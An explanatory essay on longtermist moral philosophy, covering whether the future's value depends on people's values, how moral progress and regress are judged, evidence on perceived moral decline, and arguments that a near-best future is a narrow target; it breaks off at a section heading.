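# Future people's values, the risk of moral regress, and the long-run value of the future

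## What does it mean for the value of the future to depend on people's values?

The value of the future is how good the whole future is, by some stated moral standard. People's values are what they care about and act on, including their moral views. These are different things, so a society can be fully convinced of its values and still build a future worth very little, while a society that doesn't care about future generations might leave them a good world by luck.

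Whether the value of the long-run future depends on the values of the people who shape it is a question in moral philosophy. It comes up most often in work on longtermism, which *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) describes as a particular concern with making the long-term future go well. Philosophers cannot settle the question alone, because the answer depends partly on how moral views have changed in the past and whether those changes lasted. Most people today think that the abolition of slavery made the world better, but that leaves open whether the ban will still hold in a thousand years and whether the value of everything after that depends on it.

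### Terms

Nobody knows how the future will go, so writers on the subject compare expected values. To find an expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3.

Moral progress is a lasting change for the better in moral beliefs, motives, norms or institutions. Moral regress is the loss of earlier progress, or a lasting moral change for the worse. Value drift is gradual change in a society's values that nobody decided on, and it can lead to progress or regress. Regress can also be quick and deliberate, as when a conqueror reintroduces slavery.

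Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and antirealists deny this. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) holds that both can ask whether the future will be better or worse. A realist can ask whether it will match the correct moral view, and an antirealist can ask whether it will match the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. This translation works, but the antirealist must also say whose preferences set the standard, because two people might reflect ideally and end up with different ones.

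Total utilitarianism is one such standard: the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, raises a difficulty for the idea that we can help people in the far future. A policy today changes who exists later. If it causes Bob to exist instead of Angela, it hasn't made anyone's life better than it would have been. A total utilitarian can simply reply that the world with Bob is still better if Bob is happier than Angela would have been, even though it is better for nobody in particular. Many philosophers reject total utilitarianism because it ranks a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with excellent lives. But the value of the future can depend on people's values under any standard that ranks whole futures.

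### Three conditions

The value of the future depends on people's values only if three things are true. Different values must lead to futures of different worth. The people who hold those values must be able to steer events. And the differences must last, rather than fading with time or disappearing because everyone later comes to agree.

Different values may not lead to futures of very different worth. MacAskill compares reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island. If the island is large and close to port, crews with different ideas of navigation will all land on it. Similarly, if nearly every peaceful and prosperous society comes close to the best possible, it matters little which values prevail in it. The essay *Past and future trajectory changes* describes an extreme version, a world with only two possible long-run outcomes, extinction and utopia. In that world, better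 values could do good only by making extinction less likely.

Having good values is different from having the power to shape the future. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, responds to the optimistic argument that the people who care most about the future will end up shaping it. Crawford treats a group's influence at any time as the number of its members multiplied by the influence of the average member. A popular morality whose followers hold no offices, money or weapons may therefore have less influence than a small and ruthless movement. Crawford adds that people with good values might have plenty of influence and still fail to make the future go well. They may misjudge the consequences of their choices.

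To illustrate when a change lasts, Greaves and colleagues describe a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the turf, the wind rolls it about, so a small push now doesn't help us predict where it will be in an hour. Once it drops into a hole, it stays there. A change in values that later events can undo is like a push to the ball while it is still on the turf.

Values might last longer than most things. Ordinarily we can assume that later people will be able to fix the problems we leave behind. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, points out that this assumption weakens when values themselves change, because later people may not see the change as a problem. A generation that has stopped caring about cruelty, for example, will not try to fix its indifference. The extreme case is lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes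 remain likely. Toby Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if humanity's values might become fixed at some stage, improving them now may mean better guidance for millions of years.

However, people might come to agree later. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were aiming at flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses this example to show that people might reach a very good future even if only a narrow range of futures qualifies. If people with different values would all aim at the same thing after enough reflection, their present disagreements would affect only how soon they reached it.

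### An invented example

Take a scale on which 0 is a future with nothing of worth in it and 100 is the best future that could feasibly happen. Suppose that two sets of values might come to shape the world. People with generous values care about strangers, later generations and any creature that can suffer, and a future in their hands is worth 80. People with narrow values care about their own group, and a future in their hands is worth 20. If the chance that generous values prevail is 60%, the expected value of the future is

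0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56.

Now some change in education or politics raises the chance to 70%:

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62.

The gain is 6 points, which is the change in probability (0.1) multiplied by the difference in worth (60).

If any one of the conditions fails entirely, the same shift from 60% to 70% does not change the expected value. If both futures are worth 50, the expected value is 50 at either probability. Even if the futures differ in principle, rivalry between states could force every government into the same policies whatever its citizens care about. If those policies lead to a future worth 40, the future is worth 40 whether citizens have generous or narrow values. And if people with narrow values immediately adopt generous ones, both paths lead to a future worth 80.

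More often, a condition will fail only in part. If people with narrow values do change them, but only after the first hundredth of the future has passed, and value accumulates evenly over time, the narrow path is worth 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.4. The ten-point shift in probability then adds 0.06 instead of 6. Uncertainty also reduces the gain. Suppose there is an even chance that the holders of the prevailing values can steer events at all and, if they can, an even chance that the differences last. The expected gain falls from 6 to 1.5, because the shift achieves nothing in the other cases.

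The scores of 80 and 20 reflect someone's moral standard. Someone convinced of the narrow values might swap them, and then the same change in education would lower the expected value of the future from 44 to 38.

### Where the question came from

Much of the present discussion goes back to work on existential risk, which Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Values matter to the second part of this definition because humanity could survive and still waste most of its potential. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a stable world government founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions chooses to bring about only a small part of the good it could achieve. In another, which Bostrom called a "whimper", an advanced civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually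 and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost disappeared, possibly without anyone choosing this outcome.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reclassified existential risks and called one class "flawed realization". In these cases, humanity reaches something close to the greatest technological power possible, but in a way that secures only a small part of the achievable value and that nobody can later correct. Whether humanity is extinct is a matter of fact, but calling a future flawed requires a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledged, and ours may be wrong. Even if a reliable genie granted humanity any future we all agreed to wish for, we might choose one that only seemed best at the time. Bostrom therefore emphasised preserving and improving our ability to recognise what is valuable, and listed avoiding the corruption of our values along the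 way as one of the things to aim for.

Beckstead's doctoral thesis shifted attention from single catastrophes to the whole path of the future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) contrasts it with Bostrom's 2003 argument that total utilitarianism tells us to maximise the chance of humanity settling space. Beckstead started from somewhat broader assumptions and concluded that the general trajectory along which our descendants develop matters most. We can picture a trajectory as a set of graphs showing wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Some good deeds only move the world along these graphs faster. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, for example, someone else would have done so a little later. Other events change the shape of the graphs. Beckstead gives the framing of the US Constitution as a possible example, because different framers could easily have written a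 different document, and the actual one has proved hard to alter. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might also change the graphs' shape, by making a small improvement that persists. Beckstead called the supporting arguments highly speculative and did not claim great confidence in the conclusion.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the question to general readers, along with a three-part test for how much a change matters in the long run. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the extent to which it depends on a few particular actions, without which it would not have come about for a very long time, or ever. The novel *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, since nobody but Charlotte Brontë would have written it. The extinction of the glyptodonts, large armoured mammals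 that early hunters killed off, is extremely persistent but probably not very contingent, because if those hunters had not killed them off, others would have.

A technical companion to the book, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, puts the test into a formula. Let *V* be the value that some feature of the world contributes, let *T* be how long the feature lasts, and let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences that an event makes to them. Then

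significance × persistence × contingency = (Δ*V* / Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T* / *T*) = Δ*V*.

Because the three are multiplied, the event makes no difference if any of them is zero. When the outcome is uncertain, expected values replace *V* and *T*. The 80/20 example fits this version if the future lasts 1,000 centuries and the feature is the prevalence of generous values. After the shift, generous values are expected to last 700 centuries, and the shift accounts for 100 of those, so contingency is 1/7. The generous future is worth 60 points more than the narrow one over 1,000 centuries, so significance is 0.06 points per century. The product, 0.06 × 700 × 1/7, is again 6. Power to steer is part of significance rather than a separate factor, because values that nobody can act on add little to the world however long people hold them.

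MacAskill and colleagues warn against averaging each uncertain factor separately and then multiplying the averages. Suppose that a new norm, which no one would otherwise have adopted, is equally likely to add 10 units of value a century for 10 centuries or 2 units a century for 2 centuries. The expected gain is the average of 100 and 4, which is 52. Multiplying the average significance by the average persistence gives only 6 × 6 = 36, because it ignores that in this example the norm lasts longer if it does more good per century.

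Plant doubts that any historical example in the book convincingly passes the test. The book's longest case is the abolition of slavery, and Plant finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened without the early campaigners. Bringing it forward by 300 years, a generous estimate, would be a great achievement, but 300 years is a short time in an argument about the next million. In the formula, if freedom from slavery lasts a million years, contingency is 300 in a million, and the campaigners' contribution is 300 years of freedom however long the future turns out to be. But even a 1% chance that slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole million years is worth 10,000 years of freedom in expectation, more than thirty times Plant's figure.

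## By whose standards is a change in values progress or regress?

Significance, persistence and contingency measure how much difference an event makes. Whether the difference is good depends on the standard we judge it by. A slaveholder in 1800 could have accepted every figure in a calculation of how much difference abolition would make and still judged that difference to be bad.

### Possible standards

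The simplest standard is the moral views that people hold today. Almost everyone now rejects slavery and the binding of girls' feet, so the end of these practices counts as progress. In *Moral progress*, a survey of the field, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) observe that several authors start from such examples and then ask how the changes came about. Critics reply that this takes the present order for granted. It also leaves us no way to find out that today's views are wrong, because any departure from them is regress by definition.

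We might instead judge changes by the values we would hold after reflection. When people reflect, they often discover that two of their views conflict. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, cites the philosopher Victor Kumar's example of a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat. When a vegetarian friend asks what the difference is, the dog owner must either find one or change his mind. On this standard, a change in values is progress if it brings people closer to the values they would reach through such reflection. This lets us admit that our current values may be wrong. But, like the antirealist, we still have to choose whose reflection counts.

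Moral realists don't have to choose whose standards to use. If slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks, it was wrong in ancient Athens, even though Aristotle saw nothing unjust in fighting wars to capture slaves. But it is hard to know what the moral truths are, because we can look for them only with the moral judgement we already have. Sauer and colleagues describe a sceptical argument that if morality has progressed, earlier people were deeply wrong about it, and we can't rule out that we are too.

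Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) offers a functional test of moral progress. Kitcher thinks that moral norms arose to overcome altruism failures, in which people do not respond enough to one another's needs, and that norms improve when they do this job better. An advantage of this test is that we can partly check it by observing, for example, how well people cooperate. However, a rigid caste system might seem to pass by keeping the peace for centuries. Kitcher could answer that ignoring the needs of the lower castes is an altruism failure, but this assumes that their needs count as much as anyone else's, a moral claim that the upper castes would dispute.

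Rahel Jaeggi, in *Progress and Regression* (2025), judges a change by how it comes about rather than by its content. A society progresses when it learns from its crises and gets better at solving problems, and it regresses when something systematically blocks this learning. Jaeggi hopes this approach avoids ranking other cultures against the West. Hanno Sauer replied in 2025 that such learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. The Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference drew on experience to solve the problem of how to murder millions of people. Banning thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, made things better even if nobody's ability to solve problems improved. Jaeggi could say that a regime that silences its victims has blocked learning, but this reply requires a moral view about whose voices a society must hear. How a change comes about may work better as evidence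 of progress than as a definition of it. We have more reason to trust a change in values if people adopt it after open argument than if they adopt it out of terror.

### The hindsight problem

Our values came from the same history that we use them to judge, so, as Forethought points out, it is trivial that past values moved towards ours. *Whither Moral Progress?* puts the objection in terms of a random walk, a series of steps in random directions. If we measure progress only by distance from our current values, even a random walk will seem to have been heading towards them all along.

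Suppose that there are 100 moral issues on which a society must answer yes or no. In each generation, each answer has a 10% chance of flipping, for no reason at all. Let *a* be the expected share of issues on which people *k* generations away agree with us. One generation further off, they agree with us if they agreed before and the answer did not flip, or if they disagreed and it did:

next *a* = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*.

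Agreement starts at 100% and its distance from 50% shrinks by a fifth with every generation, which gives

*a* = (1 + 0.8^*k*) / 2.

The formula applies both forward and backward in time, because two generations agree on an issue whenever the answer has flipped an even number of times between them. The table compares our verdict with that of people who lived five generations ago.

| Generation judged | Agreement with us | Agreement with people five generations ago |
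|---|---|---|
| 10 generations ago | 55% | 66% |
| 5 generations ago | 66% | 100% |
| 1 generation ago | 90% | 70% |
| Today | 100% | 66% |
| 5 generations from now | 66% | 55% |
| 10 generations from now | 55% | 52% |

Although nobody in the example learns or forgets anything, we see agreement with our values rise over a long period from near chance to a peak in the present, then fall. People five generations ago would see the same rise, but with the peak in their own time, and they would think we had got about a third of all moral questions wrong.

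*For the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* describes movement away from our values as degeneration. A commenter on the post objects that values that merely drift become different, not worse. This is right if we want a standard that favours no generation. Judged by our current values, though, a future that gets 34 issues out of 100 wrong is worse, whatever caused the errors. For example, someone who thinks that torture is wrong would still object to its return if it came about by chance.

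Moral progress may be real despite the hindsight problem. If moral views had improved over ten generations, agreement with us would have risen, just as it would have if they had only drifted. To tell improvement from drift, we need a feature of history that we would expect from one but not the other.

### Did people discover that liberal values are correct?

The philosopher Michael Huemer believes that history has such features. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he uses "liberal" broadly, for views that recognise people as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. Medieval Europeans could be executed for gossip or for stealing cabbages. Today slavery is illegal in every country, and most of the world has abolished torture. Women began to win the vote in large numbers around 1920. Europe's annual murder rate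 fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3.

Huemer gives three reasons for thinking that this was not a random walk. The changes on different issues fit a single moral outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. The last point matters because independent drift would make societies diverge, whereas Huemer sees them converging. In the coin-flip example, two societies that start with identical values and drift independently for five generations are separated by ten generations' worth of flips, and will agree on only 55% of issues.

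His explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have slowly been discovering this. Upbringing and self-interest bias everyone's moral views, but people who are slightly less biased notice some of their society's errors, though they rarely move far from what their neighbours believe. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but couldn't accept tolerating atheists. Reformers tend to win arguments because they are more rational than their opponents, and the same abilities tend to give them influence by helping them become writers or leaders. The next generation starts with the improved values and can improve them a little further.

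Huemer also answers those who say we oppose slavery only because of when and where we grew up. Most of us believe the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because our society's experts say so, and in another century we would have trusted experts who were wrong. We still know the Earth's age, because our experts worked it out by a reliable method. In the same way, a belief we absorb from our culture can be knowledge if our culture reached it reliably.

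Hopster accepts that there has been a broad liberal trend, although he thinks selection bias and a Western perspective exaggerate it. He denies that moral truth is the best explanation. The changes that Huemer treats as a striking coincidence influenced one another. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism strengthened each other, and campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights. Societies also influenced one another. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together at the United Nations, after living through the same war, rather than each arriving at it separately. If winning one reform makes the next one easier, this kind of influence could produce a long run of changes in one direction even if moral truth played no part.

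Material conditions also changed in similar ways across many countries. Hopster cites the historian's work of Nigel Pleasants on abolition. People had disputed the morality of slavery long before the abolitionist movement gained momentum, and the movement succeeded once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. If moral insight had been the main trigger, we would expect abolition to have come sooner. Similarly, Sauer and colleagues report a view that murder fell in Europe largely because states became better at keeping the peace, rather than because people became less willing to kill. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, attributes much of the change in values to rising wealth. It also questions whether values have converged, since it isn't obvious that moral opinions vary less today than they did thousands of years ago.

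Huemer can fairly reply that insight and opportunity were both necessary, and that slow discovery always needs favourable conditions, but this reply weakens the inference from the trend to moral truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that people can come to agree through causes unrelated to good reasoning, so the realist needs a separate argument that they agreed for the right reasons. Hopster's account also has a gap, because he gives consistency an important role in reform but admits that a demand for consistency can lead people to include fewer others as well as more. Wealth, trade and the need to cooperate must therefore explain most of the trend towards inclusion.

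The trend is good evidence against the view that each change in values is random and independent of the others, but it is much weaker evidence for moral realism. Belief in moral progress doesn't require realism either. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) defends moral progress and rejects the realist explanation of it.

### The record under different standards

Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Even if he is right, liberalism is only one standard, and these changes do not all count as progress by other standards.

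Forethought describes how recent history might look to a total utilitarian. Families have become much smaller over the last two centuries. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Imprisonment has risen enormously. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Excessive caution about new technology may also have held back nuclear power and useful medicines. Forethought acknowledges that even utilitarians could dispute each example. People may overlook such cases partly because calling a popular change regress risks social disapproval.

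For each example, we should ask whether values changed or only their results. Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, imagines adding one slightly happy person to a world and leaving everyone else as they were. Jamieson denies that this is moral progress, and concludes that "we cannot simply breed our way to moral progress". A total utilitarian can agree while still thinking that the extra person makes the world better, because moral progress requires a lasting improvement in something like norms or motives. A norm in favour of large families could be such an improvement by total utilitarian standards. Factory farming raises the same doubt about regress. According to *The moral circle is not a circle*, farmed animals were already well outside Western society's moral concern, so industrial methods probably didn't reduce that concern. On this view, the suffering grew because technology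 increased the harm that existing indifference could cause.

Many people picture moral progress as an expanding circle that takes in the family, then the nation, then all of humanity and perhaps animals. *The Narrowing Circle*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects cases that do not fit this picture. Ancient Greeks consulted the gods on matters of state and gave them treasure. Families tended their ancestors' graves and felt bound by their wishes. Today most of us can't name our great-grandparents, and courts do not enforce a dead person's will forever. Medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them. States have adopted judicial torture, dropped it and adopted it again. To someone who thinks a fetus has full moral status, widespread abortion could outweigh centuries of progress.

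Some of these changes concern facts more than values. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's argument that we don't execute witches only because we don't believe they exist, and that nobody deserves praise for sparing people who don't exist. Similarly, if Apollo is a fiction, ending sacrifices to him deprived nobody, and a Greek who stopped believing in Apollo could have stopped sacrificing to him without changing his values. The dead are a harder case, because we agree with our ancestors that earlier generations existed but give the wishes of the dead less weight than our ancestors did.

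Whether a smaller moral circle is a loss depends on the standard. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, argues that it can be an improvement, since people can extend concern to things that have no interests. He also separates the circle's width, meaning who counts at all, from its depth, meaning how much they count. Most past societies counted women but gave their interests too little weight, so much of the progress since then has been in depth. Some progress is a change in which actions people consider wrong, not in who counts. For example, people stopped condemning interracial relationships and started condemning sexual harassment.

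The standards agree about some things. Liberals, nearly all utilitarians, and anyone who measures progress by people's freedom to shape their own lives would call the end of chattel slavery an improvement. Jamieson notes that we can claim progress without ranking every possible state of the world. We may know that A is better than B and have no idea how either compares with C. So we can be confident that abolition was progress even if there is no answer to whether the world of 2026 is better overall than the world of 1726. Jamieson adds that if equality were the only thing that mattered, we might think morality has been declining since people lived as hunter-gatherers.

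### The belief that people are getting worse

When psychologists ask about ordinary kindness and honesty, people tend to judge their own time unfavorably, contrary to what the hindsight problem suggests. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions about whether morality was changing, which pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said that it was getting worse, and the proportion was about the same in every decade. Results from 59 other countries were similar.

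The psychologists then ran their own studies. In 2020 they asked 698 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In another study, 387 people gave ratings for years before and after their birth. They saw no decline over the 40 years before they were born, with averages of 5.05, 5.14 and 5.13 at twenty-year intervals, but their ratings then fell to 4.96 for the year they turned 20 and 4.27 for 2021.

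To find out whether people had become less kind, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. One asked whether respondents had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue during the past year. The 107 questions drew answers from about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. On average, the survey year explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. If morality had declined as steadily as people believe, the answers should have worsened over time.

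Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases work together. People hear more about strangers' bad behaviour than about their good behaviour, which makes the present look bad, and unpleasant memories fade faster than pleasant ones, which makes the past look good. This would explain why people see no decline before they were born, a period they have no memories of, and why they think the people they know personally have improved. The studies fit this explanation but do not prove it.

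These results cover everyday conduct over a few decades. They don't measure whether people's moral views have improved, and Americans do see progress on some questions of that sort. For example, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had got better. Self-reports may also miss changes in behaviour, although a question about queues leaves less room for shifting standards than one about "morality" does. But respondents blamed the decline they perceived partly on younger people being worse than the older people they replaced, and if every generation has this impression while answers about actual behaviour stay flat, the impression is poor evidence of moral regress.

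### Would our ancestors have condemned us?

Many of our ancestors would have been appalled by our views on religion, sex and the authority of fathers, but we think they would have been wrong to call these changes regress. Our successors will probably hold some views that appal us too, so our dislike of those views is weak evidence of regress. Readers of the blog Cold Takes drew the bleaker conclusion that future people will judge us as harshly as we judge the past, and that all of it is just random change.

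How much dislike proves depends on how well it separates bad changes from good ones. Suppose that a change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, by whatever standard we have chosen, and that people would dislike 90% of the changes for the worse. If they would also dislike 90% of the improvements, simply because these are unfamiliar, their dislike is no evidence at all, and the chance that a disliked change is for the worse stays at 50%. If they would dislike 60% of the improvements, the chance rises to

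0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If they would dislike only 10% of the improvements, it rises to 90%. Our ancestors' reactions suggest that people often dislike improvements, but only if we assume that we are right and they were wrong. Someone who doubts all present values has no reason to think our ancestors were mistaken.

The symmetry argument therefore works best against people whose only objection to a future value is that it is strange to them. It also works against the claim that one's own generation has reached the peak of moral progress, if the only evidence is that earlier generations thought differently.

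A change in values is easier to judge when it rests on a factual belief. Many people who burned witches believed that witches were killing their neighbours. If our successors adopt a cruel policy because of a similar mistake, we can object to the mistake, and they would have to agree if they discovered it. But they may also know that some animal feels pain when we assume it feels none, and we would then have reason to defer to them.

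Generations also rarely disagree completely. Sauer points out that when we say people in the American South accepted slavery 200 years ago, we leave out the enslaved, who did not need modern values to object. If a future society enslaves some of its members, many people there will share our objection, so we will not be imposing the tastes of a distant century on it.

Sauer would also ask people who have tried both ways of living which they prefer, and he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. The test has to include those who would suffer from a practice, because rulers can bring it back without asking them. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, communist and fascist regimes after the nineteenth-century abolitions used slave labour on a scale never seen before, but this is evidence against the test only if the labourers' views don't count.

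Finally, the symmetry argument may not change our aims even when it lowers our confidence. A realist who learns that past generations were sure of false moral views should become less sure of her own. An antirealist who judges by her current values might accept the argument and still try to prevent future cruelty, because she cares about the victims, not about whether later people will approve. Her ancestors had the same kind of reason to try to prevent her values. The argument also doesn't show that our successors will be right. Even if every past generation was wrong to fear the next, we can expect the pattern to continue only if whatever made the earlier changes good still operates.

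## How much does a future's worth vary with the values of the people who run it?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future could be good under almost any values, with no poverty or war and people living as they like, and still miss most of the value that is possible. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go.

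These fractions come from a scale on which extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100. A future scores 50 if it is as good as a coin flip between the two. So the claim that a peaceful, happy world scores below 50 means that the coin flip would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and they add that someone could believe it and still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

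### Catastrophes that nobody notices

A society can commit serious wrongs without knowing it. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, and gives two reasons to think we are living through one. One is that nearly every past society was guilty of such wrongdoing, often while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, crucified people and owned slaves, but considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. Abolishing it was progress, but they didn't realise how much more was needed.

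The other reason is that there are many ways to go wrong. If we are 95% confident that each of 15 independent practices is not a catastrophe, the chance that none of them is one is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Mistakes are also possible in opposite directions. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year for decades. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million American pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people a year.

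Williams thinks 15 practices and a 5% risk for each are conservative figures. But the chance that we have made no mistakes is 46% only if the risks are independent. If our confidence in all the practices rests on the same way of thinking, we will tend to be wrong about them together, and the chance could be as high as 95%. Williams also assumes moral realism, but an antirealist could make the same calculation.

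Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" for any large loss of value, whether or not anyone is to blame. They observe that people with opposing moral views agree that one is happening now. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and environmentalists to the loss of species. On each of these views, a rich modern world has lost much of its potential worth.

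### Mistakes that wealth would not fix

Some of these problems might disappear as the world gets richer. To test this, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer. This world could still contain a serious mistake, and its inhabitants might never notice because it would not make them unhappy.

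The people who run the future might be wrong about how many people there should be. To a total utilitarian, a population of a hundred billion would be far too small, because it is a tiny fraction of the number who could live happily around other stars. But a larger population could also be a mistake. On critical-level views, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and makes the world worse if it falls short. Suppose that the level is 10, and that a company runs a billion digital minds, each of which has a brief life with a wellbeing of 1. A total utilitarian counts this as a gain of 1 billion, while on the critical-level view it is a loss of 9 billion.

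If people own digital minds like other software, those minds may have far worse lives than they could have had, and owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. If digital minds can vote, they may soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if what matters depends on distinctively human values. People could also misunderstand what makes a life go well. The main theories of wellbeing mostly agree in practice today, since better health or education improves a life on all of them, but they will disagree once people can design minds from scratch. A machine in permanent bliss might be the best possible use of resources if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship and knowledge.

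Wealth also does not reliably improve the treatment of animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering in animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

### Value as a product of factors

A single mistake can remove most of a future's value if the things that make a future good multiply rather than add up, much as chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. Suppose that a future's worth is the product of ten factors, such as freedom, happiness, diversity and the treatment of animals, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on every factor is worth 0.9^10, or about 35% of the best possible future, and one that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.05 on the tenth is worth 5%.

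In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version, each factor gets an independent random score, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and a future's worth is the product of its scores. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average worth of a future is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth about 0.034, only about 7% as much as one better than 99.9% of them, which is worth about 0.48.

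The model shows how a narrow target could arise, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If a future's worth is the average of the ten factors instead of their product, 90% on each gives 90% overall. The result also depends on whether the factors are independent. Suppose a society has a 90% chance of getting each of ten moral questions right, and any wrong answer makes the future worthless. If the answers are independent, the expected worth is again 35%. If a single habit, such as listening to critics, decides all ten answers together, the expected worth is 90%, but all of it depends on that habit.

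### Which moral theories make the target narrow?

Theories also differ over how a future's worth grows with its size. On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good a future can be, while on a bounded view, extra good things add less and less as a future approaches the maximum.

Under total utilitarianism, value has no upper limit and is roughly proportional to the resources that people use well. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so a superb civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value it could have. Using all the galaxies would not be enough to achieve most of that value, because some uses are probably far better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. He was probably exaggerating, but if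 other kinds of mind could have experiences that much better than ordinary ones, filling the galaxies with ordinary happiness would lose most of the possible value.

An upper limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference to how much the worth of our future can vary. Suppose other civilisations have already created a trillion happy worlds, and each additional world adds slightly less value than the last. Our second ten worlds would add almost as much as our first ten, so a future in which we create ten is still only about half as good as one in which we create twenty.

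The target can be wide only if the ceiling applies to humanity's own contribution and is low enough to reach. Even then, the result depends on whether we apply the ceiling to good and bad things separately or subtract the bad from the good first. Suppose, as an invented example, that *x* happy star systems are worth *x* / (*x* + 1), so that one is worth half the maximum and each further one adds less. Suppose also that a miserable system is as bad as a happy one is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that about 10^22 stars are reachable. The table shows the value of three futures as a percentage of the best, in which every system is happy.

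| Future | Value proportional to size | Low ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Low ceiling, bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One happy system and nothing else | almost 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10^22 systems, all happy except one | almost 100% | just under 50% | almost 100% |
| 10^22 systems, 60% happy and 40% miserable | 20% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

If we count good and bad separately, one miserable star system among 10^22 cancels half the worth of all the rest. A mostly great future must then contain almost nothing bad, so the target is again narrow. The target is wide only on the view in the last column, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe. On that view, if a million galaxies of misery exactly balance a million galaxies of happiness, the future is worth nothing, but adding one happy star system raises its worth to half the maximum. If there is no limit to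 how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a nearly perfect one, so extinction may look attractive.

The proportional view implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will be more confident that this is wrong than they are in any argument for the view. Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey of theories is incomplete, because they set aside views on which some futures are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as others.

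Someone who is unsure between theories could average their scores, but the result depends on how she compares their scales. Suppose that every theory scores the best feasible future at 100, and that common-sense utopia scores 0.01 on an unbounded view and 80 on each of two bounded ones. If she finds all three equally likely, its average is about 53, which counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it gives the best feasible future the same score on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight in a choice about, say, saving a thousand lives to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods they find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence, so fewer futures count as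 mostly great.

### Could ordinary motives be enough?

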